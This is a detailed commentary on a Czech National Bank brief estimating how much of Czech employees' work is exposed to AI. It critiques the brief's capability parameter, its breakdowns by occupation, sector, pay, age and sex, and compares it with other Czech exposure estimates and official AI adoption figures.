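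The mistake could easily produce a misleading headline figure of 750,000 people, a quarter of the roughly three million employees the earnings survey represents. Nothing in the brief supports that number. Livorova and Švéda could settle the question by publishing the share of employees who score above each of several thresholds.

Even "a quarter of tasks" is a loose description, because the score does not count tasks. "A quarter of the work" would be closer.

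### Comparison with the United States

At the same AI capability level (κ = 3.2), the model's average for the United States is about 25%, 1.8 percentage points above the Czech figure.

Auer and colleagues looked for the capability level (κ) at which their model would reproduce other researchers' estimates. One of these, by Hatzius and co-authors (2023), was that US exposure is 25%. The model matched it at a κ of 3.2, so its US average is not an independent finding. The Czech average shows how exposure changes when Czech jobs replace American ones in a model that already gives about 25% for the United States.

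One would expect a lower Czech figure because the country has so much manufacturing. The gap may be small because the United States also has many low-scoring workers, for example in restaurants, shops and personal care.

Errors in the method could also explain a gap of this size. The gap would disappear if the scores of three large Czech occupations, each with about 3% of employees, were each 20 percentage points too low. Coverage also differs, because the US employment figures include government staff and public school teachers, most of whom the Czech data appear to leave out. It is safer to conclude that the two countries have similar exposure in this model than that Czechia has less.

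### Occupations

The most exposed employees, such as text editors, prepare, sort, search, summarise or interpret information. The least exposed, such as concrete finishers, do work that is physical or depends on contact with people, tools, animals or land.

Low exposure may last longer in some of these jobs than in others. A concrete finisher's exposure would stay low even if AI became much better at language, but a hotel receptionist's could rise quickly if guests were happy to check in with an AI system.

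Livorova and Švéda also describe the most exposed work as communication-intensive. Under their method, this can only mean communication on a computer, such as emails and reports.

### Sectors

Exposure is highest in finance and insurance and in information and communication services. Livorova and Švéda attribute this to how much of the work in these sectors involves documentation, software, analysis and contact with clients. Exposure is lowest in mining and quarrying and in accommodation and food services, where more of the work is physical, happens at a particular site or consists of serving customers.

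These averages depend on the mix of jobs in a sector, so office workers in a sector with low average exposure can be as exposed as those in a sector with a high average. Suppose that office staff score 45% everywhere. A mine with 10 office staff and 90 manual workers who score 4% would average about 8%. A bank with 80 office staff and 20 guards, cleaners and drivers who score 5% would average 37%.

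Auer and colleagues call industries such as production and farming "technology-limited" because a lack of computer work keeps their scores down. Mining also fits this description.

Some of the brief's sector letter codes differ from those in older statistics. The brief uses L for finance and K for information services, as in the latest version of the EU's industry classification. In the previous version, K was finance and L was real estate.

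### Districts

Prague, Brno and Hradec Králové, which have many office and professional jobs, are among the most exposed districts. The brief's map counts employees where they work, not where they live. Someone who lives in Kladno, a town near Prague, and works for a Prague bank counts towards Prague's average. If the bank cut that job, a household in Kladno would lose the income, and shops there could lose business. The map is therefore a better guide to where AI could change work than to where families would feel the effects. For studying household debt, which interests the central bank, a map based on where employees live would be more useful.

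Averages for small districts may also be less reliable. The survey includes all large firms but only a few of the small ones, so one big factory could supply most of a rural district's records. Unless Livorova and Švéda used the survey's weights, the factory would count for too much, and the district would probably look less exposed than it is.

### Pay

Better-paid employees are more exposed on average, largely because more of them work in offices.

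Average exposure is slightly lower, however, among employees who earn more than CZK 100,000 a month (about €4,000, more than twice the average Czech wage in 2024). Livorova and Švéda suggest this may be because the group includes more senior managers, strategists and specialists, whom AI can support without affecting so much of the job. They did not test this explanation.

The way the model calculates scores suggests a similar explanation. Senior jobs tend to require more difficult skills, and managers spend much of their time in meetings, which the model does not count. For example, a finance clerk might spend 75% of the time on a computer, and AI might be capable of 60% of the skills the job requires, for a score of 45%. If the figures for the company's finance director were 50% and 30%, the score would be only 15%.

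The dip may therefore depend on the value the authors chose for κ. In the US simulations by Auer and colleagues, further gains at the highest levels of AI capability mostly affect the best-paid occupations.

The results for pay also overlap with those for place and sector. Prague has higher wages and more office jobs than most of the country, and finance and information services pay well. An average for each pay band cannot separate the influence of pay from that of place or sector.

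### Education and age

Each occupation has one exposure score, so all the differences between groups of employees come from the jobs they hold. The averages do not isolate an effect of education, age or sex.

Employees with a university or other tertiary education are more exposed than those without. Livorova and Švéda explain that AI is most relevant to occupations that already rely on formal knowledge, writing, analysis and digital tools. They add that this higher exposure does not mean education makes people vulnerable.

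Graduates' jobs usually involve more computer time, which raises their exposure score in the model, but they also require harder skills, which lowers it. The Czech result implies that computer time has the larger effect at κ = 3.2. There are many exceptions. A surgeon probably scores low despite years of higher education, and an office clerk who left school at 19 may score very high.

Exposure rises sharply at the start of working life, stays high in the prime working years and then falls gradually among older employees. According to Livorova and Švéda, younger and prime-age employees more often have digital jobs, while older ones may more often work in less exposed occupations. The early rise probably also occurs because most full-time employees aged 19 or 20 have no degree, and graduates start work a few years later.

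The age pattern comes from comparing people of different ages in a single year, so it does not show how exposure changes over a career. Someone aged 60 in 2024 started work in the 1980s, when few Czech offices had computers and fewer people went to university than today. Today's 30-year-olds may stay in highly exposed occupations until they retire.

One of the brief's charts divides employees by both age and education, so readers can compare older and younger employees with the same level of schooling. However, the employees in each group can still differ in sex, sector and region.

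### Women and men

Women are more exposed than men at almost every age, and the gap is clearest between about 25 and 50. Livorova and Švéda warn against reading this as an effect of gender itself. They say it mainly reflects the different occupations of women and men, though in their data occupation is the only possible explanation.

The authors think women are more exposed than men probably because more of them work in administrative, professional, education, finance, health and service jobs. Administration and finance fit the method well. Education and health are less convincing explanations, because the data appear to leave out most teachers and many health workers. The authors also mention routine contact with clients, although elsewhere in the brief they list work that depends on dealing with people among the least exposed. Office and clerical jobs probably explain more of the gap, and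 comparing women's and men's scores by occupation would show whether they do.

The brief cites two studies in support, but both measure whether people use generative AI, not how exposed their jobs are to it. *The gen AI gender gap* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024) found in a US survey from February 2024 that 37% of women and 50% of men had used it in the previous year. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Cranney and colleagues) also reports a gender gap in use, in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. Women can hold more exposed jobs and still use AI less, so these findings neither support nor contradict the Czech result.

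Other research on whether women are more exposed to AI than men gives mixed results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, finds that women and men face roughly the same occupational exposure overall. In Sweden, however, Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) found a clear gap in *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*. They linked the 2021 records of about 2.5 million workers to an index of how closely language models relate to the abilities each occupation needs. Women made up about 20% of workers in the least exposed occupations and more than 60% in the most exposed. On an exposure scale from 0 to 100, women averaged 54.8 and men 44.8. The brief uses a different scale, so this 10-point gap can't be compared with the Czech one.

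When Gardberg and colleagues then adjusted for education, experience, region, industry, public employment and employer, the gap they had found between women and men fell to less than 4 points. Differences in industry and education explained most of the reduction. The Czech averages can't be adjusted in this way.

Differences in education alone can create a gap in average exposure between women and men. Suppose graduates have an average exposure of 35% and everyone else 15%, regardless of sex. If 40% of women and 25% of men are graduates, women's average exposure is 23% and men's is 20%.

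Czech women are more exposed than men, even though exposure rises with pay and women earn less on average. This can happen when women more often work in exposed occupations, which pay better on average, but earn less than men with similar exposure. That was true in Sweden, where women earned 8.7% less than men overall, but 15.4% less once Gardberg and colleagues took account of exposure.

Czechia may have the same pattern, but the brief doesn't break down exposure by sex and pay together, so the most exposed Czech women could be well-paid analysts or clerks on modest wages.

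## What changes if AI is more capable than the score assumes

If AI can handle harder skills than the brief assumes, it can affect more than 23.2% of Czech employees' work, and much of the increase would be in better-paid office jobs. Livorova and Švéda published results for only one AI capability level, κ = 3.2. In the US version of the model, raising κ from 3.2 to 4.0 raises average exposure from about 25% to 36%.

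### Where the value of 3.2 comes from

The value is the level at which the US model reproduces the 25% estimated by Hatzius and co-authors, who assessed 13 types of work activity. It does not come from a test of any AI system. Auer and colleagues needed a κ of 3.6 to match the 30% estimated by Eloundou and co-authors, who had people judge where AI could at least halve the time a task takes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia*, however, Livorova and Švéda say that 3.2 fits the estimates of Eloundou and co-authors and of Misch and co-authors. Their claim about Eloundou's estimates does not agree with the US paper. Falck and Roehe, two economists at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, also wanted to match Eloundou's figures, but in *From potential to practice* they used 3.6 and cited the US paper for this value.

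The brief does not explain the difference. Eloundou and co-authors published several exposure measures, which differ in how much they count software built on language models, so Livorova and Švéda may have meant a lower one. They may also regard 25% and 30% as close enough. The other study, *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), simulated the effects of AI in 31 European countries under many scenarios, using a range of evidence on which tasks AI could soon automate. The brief does not say which of that study's results the figure of 3.2 matches.

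The level of AI ability that an outside estimate implies also depends on what else the model counts. When Auer and colleagues added a quarter of the time people spend talking to others, a κ of only 2.9 reproduced the 25% and 3.1 reproduced the 30%. Their paper lists these two values in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, since higher exposure requires a higher κ.

The US paper fitted κ to two estimates from 2023, so κ reflects what researchers thought about AI three years before the brief appeared. The brief nevertheless presents 23.2% as the share of work that current AI systems can affect.

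### Exposure at other capability levels

The table shows average US exposure at several levels of κ. The last column gives a rough Czech equivalent, calculated by assuming that Czech exposure is 93% of US exposure at every level, as it is at κ = 3.2.

| AI capability level (κ) | Average US exposure | Czech average at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7% | 7% |
| 3.0 | 17–18% | 16–17% |
| 3.2 | about 25% | 23.2% (the brief's result) |
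| 3.6 | about 30% | about 28% |
| 4.0 | 36% | about 33% |
| High enough for every skill | 43.3% | about 40% |

The Czech figures, except for 23.2%, are only a guide. In the US simulation, production and transport workers nearly reach their maximum score by κ = 3.0. Czechia has many such workers, so its average may rise more slowly than the American one. The US scores are available for levels from 1 to 6, so Livorova and Švéda could calculate the true Czech values with the matches they already have.

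Exposure rises especially fast when κ is just above 3.0. Raising κ from 3.0 to 3.2 adds about seven points to the US average, slightly more than the step from 3.6 to 4.0, which is twice as large. Many occupations probably need skills at levels just above 3.0, and each skill counts in full as soon as κ passes its level. The Czech average might have been about 17% with κ at 3.0 and about 28% with κ at 3.6.

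For κ = 4.0, the table uses the 36% from the US paper's abstract, not the 43.3% from its footnote. The higher figure would require AI to have every skill in every job that involves a computer, but the paper shows that judges need active listening at level 5.0, which is above 4.0. The footnote's figure is also inconsistent with the results by pay. At high AI capability, exposure is 26% in the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 45% in the best-paid quarter, which is the most exposed. Even if the two middle quarters were also at 45%, the overall average would be only about 40%.

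The main version of the model cannot produce an exposure above 43.3% at any value of κ. Two older studies gave higher estimates, perhaps because the researchers also counted work away from a computer. In 2017, Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation, and in 2020, Webb estimated an exposure of 54.5%.

### Core and side skills

A more capable AI could also change whether employees gain or lose from it. The overall exposure score does not separate the two, so Auer and colleagues ranked the skills in each occupation by importance. They call the top third, usually 11 skills out of 33, core skills, and the rest side skills. They then calculated an exposure score for each group and used the two scores to measure substitution and complementarity:

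Substitution = core exposure

Complementarity = side exposure − core exposure

The Czech National Bank's analysis gives the example of AI that can do bookkeeping. A doctor who uses it has more time for patients, because bookkeeping is a side activity in medicine, but a bookkeeper could lose their job.

The invented complaints officer spends 60% of the day on a computer and has six skills. The core skills are therefore the two most important, reading and writing. At κ = 3.2, AI can write well enough for the job but cannot read well enough. The two skills are equally important, so core exposure is half of 60%, or 30%. Among the side skills, only negotiation is too hard for AI. The other three make up three-quarters of the side skills' total importance, so side exposure is three-quarters of 60%, or 45%.

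| κ | Core exposure | Side exposure | Complementarity (points) | Overall exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0% | 22.5% | 22.5 | 11.25% |
| 3.2 | 30% | 45% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 3.6 | 60% | 45% | −15 | 52.5% |
| 4.0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |

Between 3.2 and 3.6, AI becomes able to read the case files. Core exposure doubles, side exposure does not change, and complementarity becomes negative. In the model's terms, AI goes from partly supporting the officer to mainly threatening the job.

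*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that a worker may concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do, so the employer might still keep the job.

The split is also cruder than the doctor example suggests. The skills in the model are general ones, such as reading comprehension and mathematics, and do not include bookkeeping. A doctor needs reading comprehension for both medical records and invoices, and the model has no separate measure for each use.

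The same proportion of skills counts as core in every occupation. O*NET instead uses fixed cut-offs for relevance and importance to decide which tasks are core, so the number of core tasks can vary between occupations. When Auer and colleagues counted half of all skills as core instead of a third, complementarity peaked at a κ about 0.5 lower and was up to five points greater. When they counted only a fifth, complementarity rose more gradually and reached a slightly lower peak.

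German data give the split some support. Falck and Roehe compared each sector's scores, at κ = 3.6, with a 2024 Bundesbank survey that asked firms whether they used AI or planned to by the end of the year. AI use was more common in the more exposed sectors, and it correlated considerably more strongly with side exposure than with core exposure. They take this as a sign that AI was mostly complementing workers at the time. But only 3% of the firms used AI comprehensively, and a comparison of sectors cannot show which skills the firms were using it for.

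### Effects at different levels of pay

At κ = 2.0, AI in the US simulation mostly helps workers, with side exposure averaging around 12% and core exposure close to zero. At κ = 3.0, the results differ clearly by pay. The best-paid quarter of workers has 27% side exposure and only 5% core exposure, while the two are roughly equal in the lowest-paid quarter, which leaves almost no complementarity there.

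The gap is even wider at 4.0. In the best-paid quarter, side exposure reaches 62%, while core exposure is 20%. In the lowest-paid quarter, both are about 25%, because so much of the work is physical.

Complementarity for the lowest-paid quarter peaks at about 15 points, when κ is around 2.5. For the best-paid quarter, it peaks at about 50 points, when κ is around 3.7, and then falls steeply. At the brief's value of 3.2, complementarity would already be past its peak for low-paid American workers and still rising for high-paid ones.

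Auer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI may widen inequality before they threaten the best-paid jobs. Those jobs become vulnerable only when AI is very capable, with core exposure in the best-paid quarter reaching 60% at κ = 5.0.

This conclusion depends more on who gains from AI than on who loses. At 4.0, core exposure is only about five points higher in the lowest-paid quarter than in the highest-paid quarter, but complementarity differs by about 40 points. The simulation leaves out wages and changes in demand. If AI let each lawyer in a firm handle twice as many cases and the firm's caseload stayed the same, the firm would need fewer lawyers, even though the model would count the change as complementarity.

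The paper contrasts its conclusion with experiments in which AI helped less skilled workers most and so narrowed the gap between colleagues. Both results can be true because the experiments compare people who do the same work, while the simulation compares occupations. AI could help a new claims clerk catch up with experienced clerks while clerks as a group fall further behind managers.

Replacing skills with cognitive abilities makes little difference to the pattern by pay. Using work activities instead of skills lowers the peaks by 3.3 points on average and moves them to a κ about 0.25 higher. Counting a quarter of social time raises the peaks in all four pay groups, especially in the lower-paid half. The main version may therefore understate how much AI could help people in jobs such as reception and sales.

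The brief does not split Czech workers' exposure into core and side scores, although the US data set includes both for each occupation. Well-paid Czech employees are more exposed on average, but without the split readers cannot tell how much of that exposure concerns their core skills. Readers also cannot tell this for office clerks on modest wages, for whom the answer matters more.

### Computer time may not stay fixed

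In all these simulations, κ rises while the time people spend on a computer stays the same. The economist Omar Rachedi of Esade Business School, the discussant of the US paper at a conference in Madrid in October 2024, objected that AI can change which work involves a computer (Rachedi 2024).

For example, a doctor's conversation with a patient counts as social time in the model, so it adds nothing to the score. If an AI assistant listens to the conversation, writes the report and books the next appointment, part of that time becomes computer work.

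The effect on a score can be large. Suppose the complaints officer spends 30% of the day on calls with customers, and AI becomes able to take part in all of them. The computer share would rise from 60% to 90%. Exposure would rise from 37.5% to about 56% with no change in κ, and the maximum score would rise from 60% to 90%.

For many Czech workers, using AI in work done away from a computer would matter more than a higher κ. A machine operator who spends 10% of the day on a computer, in a job where AI already has 80% of the skills, has a score of 8%. Even an AI with every skill would raise that only to 10%. If cameras, sensors and voice tools brought AI into 30% of the operator's work, the score would be 24%. The ceiling in the simulations therefore holds only as long as people keep working the way GPT-4 estimated from the US task lists.

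Rachedi expects two phases. In the first, AI complements high-income jobs, as it does in the simulation. In the second, it may still complement high-income jobs that depend on dealing with people, but it replaces other high-income jobs. Only contact with people would then protect well-paid workers, whereas in the simulation the difficulty of their core skills protects them longest. Rachedi also said health care may need more medical assistants and fewer doctors, the reverse of what the paper's example implies. Rachedi gave no dates or estimates for these predictions.

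### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has improved a great deal since the 2023 estimates behind κ. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In METR's original analysis, the leading models' time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

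The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If a model's measured horizon were 10 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

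There is no published way to convert a time horizon, which concerns the length of a task, into a value of κ, which concerns the difficulty of a skill. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so they provide little evidence of how well AI can handle insurance claims or prepare payrolls. The time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and an employer would want a payroll system to succeed much more often than that.

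The progress suggests that 3.2 is too low for some skills, probably including mathematics. O*NET rates the mathematics that financial managers need at 3.5 and the mathematics that cost estimators need at 4.0, so at κ = 3.2 both count as beyond AI in the model. But AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and coding because, as Newsroom America explains, a computer can check the answers during training.

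Progress is slower where success is harder to check. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many well-paid office jobs combine work that a computer can check with decisions that depend on judgement, so a single κ must be too low for the first kind of work or too high for the second.

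*The AI Skills Shift* (2026) scores AI separately on 35 O*NET skills and compares the results with data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. AI tends to score lower on the skills that matter most in the occupations where people use it most, but with only 35 skills, the relationship is not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, raising κ equally for all skills could exaggerate the increase in exposure for those occupations.

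Other researchers start from evidence about AI's performance instead of choosing a κ that reproduces earlier estimates. Gomez, Gonzalez Vazquez and their co-authors (2026) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre linked 352 AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) to 14 cognitive abilities, 108 work tasks and 127 groups of occupations. Their data cover 2008 to 2024, so they can track changes in exposure, but the data exclude the most recent models.

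*The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what AI can do in nine areas with what each occupation requires, and a smaller gap means higher potential exposure. It also covers social and physical abilities, which the main version of the Czech and US model leaves out. The gap is smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, which are also among the most exposed in the Czech results.

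## Other estimates of how many Czech jobs AI affects

Most other estimates for Czechia are much higher than 23.2%. A bank's analysis from October 2026 puts 53% of workers in occupations that AI or robots could change. A 2025 study for the Labour Ministry concluded that generative AI would affect more than 40% of jobs. Both figures are compatible with the brief's, because they count every worker in an affected occupation, while the brief counts only the exposed part of each person's work. The 53% also includes the effects of robots, which the brief leaves out.

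### The 2.8 million figure

AI and robots could change the work of 2.8 million people in Czechia, more than half of all workers, according to *AI a roboti mohou proměnit práci 2,8 milionu Čechů*, a December 2026 article on the Czech business news site e15. Only three EU countries have a higher share.

The estimate almost certainly comes from UniCredit Bank. A few weeks earlier, Vojíř (2026) reported in *Kdo by se měl bát robotů a AI?* that the bank had found, using Eurostat data, that 53% of Czech employees work in exposed occupations, the fourth-highest share in the EU.

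That total combines exposure to generative AI and robots. About 37% of Czech workers are in occupations highly exposed to generative AI, and about 16% are in occupations highly exposed to robots, according to Pozri.sk's *Roboty menia fabriky, umelá inteligencia kancelárie. Slovensko čaká veľká premena trhu práce* (2026). The EU averages are 38% for generative AI and 11% for robots. Czechia therefore ranks high because of its factories, while its exposure to generative AI alone is slightly below average.

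If 2.8 million people are 53% of workers, there are about 5.3 million workers in total. Roughly 2 million of them would be in the AI group and 850,000 in the robot group.

The figure to compare with the brief's 23.2% is therefore 37%, and the two are consistent. If the 37% of workers in AI-exposed occupations had an average exposure of 50%, and everyone else averaged 7.5%, the overall average would be 23.2%.

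Pozri.sk gives neither the index UniCredit used nor how high an occupation had to score to be counted. This cut-off can greatly affect the total. Storekeepers and operators of handling trucks, for example, make up about 3% of the employees in the Czech earnings survey. If their score rose by one percentage point, the brief's average would rise by only 0.03 percentage points. But if that one point took them over a cut-off, all of them would be added to the total. UniCredit also worked with broad groups of occupations, so its total could jump by even more.

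Ľubomír Koršňák, the UniCredit analyst who presented the results, does not expect half of employees to lose their jobs. He thinks their tasks and the skills they need are more likely to change.

Koršňák also warns that the underlying labour force survey covers a country's residents and misses some of the foreigners who work in Slovak industry. Czech factories employ many foreigners too, so the 16% may be too low. The brief's earnings survey includes foreigners who work for Czech employers.

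UniCredit also found that over the past ten years, the share of EU workers in robot-exposed occupations fell from 12.2% to 10.9%, while the share in AI-exposed occupations rose from 34.8% to 38.4%. In Czechia, the robot-exposed share fell considerably, and the AI-exposed share rose slightly less than the EU average. These changes come from people doing different jobs, not from better AI. Koršňák attributes them partly to an ageing and better-educated population and to the growth of services, and cautions that factory workers whose tasks machines took over did not necessarily move into office jobs.

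### Other recent estimates

Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy, and Aspen Institute Central Europe, a non-profit organisation, published the study for the Labour Ministry in March 2025. In *Generative AI will affect over four in 10 Czech jobs*, Smith (2025) reports their estimate that generative AI will affect more than 2.3 million workers over the next decade, with the largest changes in highly skilled occupations. Many of these workers would need retraining.

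This is somewhat higher than UniCredit's 37%, as one would expect from a projection that allows for ten more years of progress. It is not an estimate of jobs lost either. Boston Consulting Group expects both the number of Czech jobs and the shortage of skilled workers to grow by 2035.

A September 2026 e15 article about a World Bank report was headlined *Česko patří mezi země, kde AI ohrožuje nejvíc pracovních míst* ("Czechia is among the countries where AI threatens the most jobs"). The report compares rich and poor countries and finds that workers in advanced economies, such as Germany and the United States, are at much greater risk. Czechia can therefore rank high worldwide and still be close to the EU average for generative AI, as UniCredit found.

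### Estimates from before 2025

Older Czech estimates mostly concerned automation in general, including industrial robots and ordinary software. They are useful mainly as a record of what people expected at the time.

Boston Consulting Group and Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Český pracovní trh se zásadně změní. Jsme na nové výzvy dostatečně připraveni?* (2022) modelled the labour market up to 2030, covering 131 occupations in 31 sectors. CNN Prima News reported a Boston Consulting Group forecast that 330,000 positions would disappear by 2030, mainly in logistics, production and shops. That is about 6% of Czech jobs, far below the shares in later studies, because the forecast leaves out positions that change but don't disappear.

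In July 2023, the Labour Ministry gave employers and trade unions two much larger figures. Technology could already automate up to 52% of work tasks, and at a medium pace of adoption it would automate 1.1 million jobs by 2030, according to Brno Daily's *Automation May Affect 1.1 Million Czech Jobs By 2030, Says Labour Ministry*. The 1.1 million is about a fifth of all jobs. The gap between the two figures reflects the speed of adoption, which the brief does not model.

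The ministry's report also cited a study that put the share of *jobs* open to automation at 51%, and Brno Daily presents this as the same conclusion as the 52% of *tasks*. The brief's conclusion similarly mixes up the two quantities. The ministry drew its estimates from studies by McKinsey, Deloitte, Boston Consulting Group and the Aspen Institute, among others, so its figures are not independent support for those studies.

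A Czech National Bank blog post that predates the brief, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the labour market* (mid-2024 or later), cites an OECD estimate that 35% of Czech employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation, compared with an OECD average of 27% and 21% in the US. For this measure, experts judged how far technology could automate about 100 skills and abilities.

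Czechia is much more at risk than the United States by the OECD's measure, but slightly less exposed in the brief's model. The likely reason is again manufacturing, which raises a country's risk of automation but lowers its exposure to AI that works with text and data.

The post also differs from the brief on who is at risk. It reports that the literature points to occupations with many low-skilled workers, although it mentions US evidence that language models may affect better-paid jobs more. In the brief, Livorova and Švéda find higher exposure among better-paid employees and graduates. The post concludes that AI seems to be more of an opportunity than a threat for advanced economies, and nothing in the brief contradicts this. Both the post and the brief express their authors' views, not the bank's official position.

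### The Technology Centre Prague model

The Czech work most similar to the brief is a 2024 model by Technology Centre Prague, which supports research and innovation policy. *Analýza dopadů generativní umělé inteligence na zaměstnání v Česku* (2024) explains that the centre's staff built the model for the update of the national AI strategy. Like Livorova and Švéda, they used O*NET ratings and the Czech earnings survey, in their case for 2022.

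The method is set out in Technologické centrum Praha's *Očekávané dopady rozvoje AI na trh práce* (2024). The centre sorted O*NET's 52 abilities into 16 groups and set aside the physical ones, which left 12. For each group, it took McKinsey's 2023 estimates of when technology would reach a median level and when it would reach a high level. It then calculated how much of each occupation's requirements AI could meet within five years and within 15:

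Replaceable share = importance of the abilities AI can reach ÷ importance of all 12 groups of abilities

This is almost the same as A in the brief's model, the share of skills within AI's ability. But the centre does not multiply the result by time spent on a computer, so its scores are usually much higher for manual jobs. It also gives each group of abilities its own dates. If McKinsey's dates are right, this is more realistic than the brief's assumption that AI has reached level 3.2 in every skill.

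The centre built its first version in 2018 with four time horizons, the longest more than 30 years. It kept only the two shortest in the 2024 version because experts by then expected AI to reach the required levels much sooner.

The centre chose O*NET over the Czech Labour Ministry's Central Database of Competences because the Czech database lacks ratings of how important each skill is to an occupation. This may be one reason Czech studies still depend on US ratings. The centre describes its regional results as only indicative, and its model does not account for cost, regulation or whether people would accept the technology.

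### How one job can be both affected and unaffected

The table compares the estimates, with those from before 2025 at the end.

| Estimate | What it counts | Technology | Threshold or assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brief, July 2026 | Share of employees' work | AI, excluding physical work | AI capability level of 3.2 | 23.2% |
| UniCredit Bank, October 2026, in Pozri.sk | People in exposed occupations | Generative AI and robots | High exposure, cut-off not given | 53% (AI 37%, robots 16%) |
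| Boston Consulting Group and Aspen Institute, March 2025, in Smith | Jobs affected | Generative AI | Within a decade | Over 40%, or 2.3 million workers |
| Technologické centrum Praha, February 2024 | Share of an occupation's non-physical abilities | Generative AI | McKinsey's dates, within 5 and 15 years | A separate share for each occupation |
| OECD, 2023, cited by the Czech National Bank | Employment in the riskiest occupations | Automation in general | Highest risk, from experts' ratings | 35% |
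| Labour Ministry, July 2023, in Brno Daily | Tasks | Automation in general | Technically possible already | Up to 52% |
| Labour Ministry, July 2023, in Brno Daily | Jobs | Automation in general | Medium pace of adoption, by 2030 | 1.1 million |

For example, a worker who assembles car parts on a production line might spend 5% of the time on a computer, entering faults and checking orders. The job requires only modest reading, listening and reasoning, so AI might have 80% of the skills it needs. The brief's method would give this worker a score of 5% × 80% = 4%.

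In Technology Centre Prague's model, the same worker could score around 80%, because the model does not account for time spent at a computer. It also leaves out the physical abilities that the job mainly requires, so that score would not mean AI could do 80% of the assembling.

UniCredit would probably count the worker as affected, but by robots. The OECD's experts might also put the job in the highest-risk category, but a study of generative AI alone would probably leave it out.

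A thousand such workers would add the equivalent of 40 full jobs to the exposed work in the brief, 1,000 people to UniCredit's 53% and nobody to its 37%. All three results are based on the same view of what happens on the production line.

### Agreement on which occupations are most affected

Recent studies of generative AI all find that it affects office work more than manual work. UniCredit's analysis lists administration, professional work and other knowledge-intensive services as more affected, and the brief ranks text editing, administration and analysis as most affected.

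The estimates agree less about which office jobs AI will affect most. Boston Consulting Group and the Aspen Institute expect the largest changes in highly skilled occupations. In the brief's model, clerks can be more exposed than lawyers or managers, although assuming a higher level of AI capability would bring the model's results closer to the two organizations' view.

Studies of automation in general rank jobs in almost the opposite order from studies of AI. The Labour Ministry expected routine manual work to change first, followed by repetitive and predictable office work. A warehouse worker could therefore be near the top of a list from 2023 and near the bottom of one from 2026, even though the job barely changed.

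Even a reliable ranking by exposure would not show which occupations will shrink. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* (2026) tries to get closer to an answer by combining exposure with how far a job needs a human and how demand for the work responds. The Czech National Bank's brief has no equivalent of the last two factors. OpenAI, which sells AI to employers, does not present its categories as forecasts.

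Livorova and Švéda do not compare their scores with any other estimate for Czechia. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* cites the International Labour Organization's (ILO) 2025 index of exposure to generative AI and the International Monetary Fund's work on differences between countries, but only as earlier research. The ILO index would be a particularly useful check because Czech occupation codes are based on the ILO's classification, so researchers could apply the index to the same records without first matching each job to a US one.

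## What surveys show about AI use in Czech firms and jobs

A claims clerk with a high exposure score may notice no change at work for years if neither the clerk nor the insurer uses AI. Official statistics show that the share of Czech firms using AI roughly doubled in a year to 35%, and that about a third of working people now use it in their jobs. Some other surveys, including the one the brief cites, give much higher figures.

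### Official figures for firms

The Czech Statistical Office's *ICT in enterprises* (2026) covers firms with at least 10 employees. Of these, 6% used AI in 2023, 11% in 2024, 18% in 2025 and just over 35% in 2026. In 2026, 74% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 50% of medium-sized firms and 30% of those with 10 to 49 employees.

The office asks about eight AI technologies and counts a firm as a user if it has at least one, according to *Statistika a umělá inteligence* (2026), an issue of the office's magazine Statistika&My. The table combines that issue's 2025 figures with 2026 figures from Hovorka's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*.

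| Technology | Czech firms, 2025 | EU firms, 2025 | Czech firms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, code or speech | 13% | 9% | 31% |
| Generating images, video or sound | 10% | 10% | about 20% |
| Analysing text | 7% | 12% | about 20% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Recognising objects or documents in images | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| At least one of the eight technologies | 18% | 20% | 35% |

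Most of the growth came from tools that generate text or images, or that read documents. Machine learning, which firms use to forecast demand or detect fraud, hardly spread.

Changes in the survey may explain a little of the increase. The office first asked about image and video tools in 2025, which raised that year's total. Its 2026 description of text analysis seems broader than the 2025 one because it includes searching for information and running chatbots. Neither change explains why the share of firms generating text, code or speech more than doubled.

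Hovorka reports that only 17% of firms pay for cloud tools based on generative AI. Many of the others probably use free versions or AI that came with software they already had.

### Use by sector

The brief's ranking of sectors by exposure matches the official figures at the top but less well further down.

| Sector | Firms using AI, 2026 | Exposure in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programming and IT | 85% | Highest |
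| Publishing and broadcasting | 74% | In between |
| Telecommunications | 63% | Highest |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 58% | In between |
| Retail | 51% | In between |
| Wholesale | 43% | In between |
| Manufacturing | 34% | In between |
| Accommodation | 29% | Lowest |
| Transport and storage | 20% | In between |
| Food and drink services | 20% | Lowest |
| Construction | 18% | In between |
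| Finance and insurance | No figure | Highest |
| Mining | No figure | Lowest |

Retail is the main surprise, since much of its work is on the shop floor. But the office counts firms, while the brief averages over employees. A chain with 200 shop assistants counts as an AI user in the official figures if its one marketing manager writes advertisements with ChatGPT, even though the assistants' work hasn't changed.

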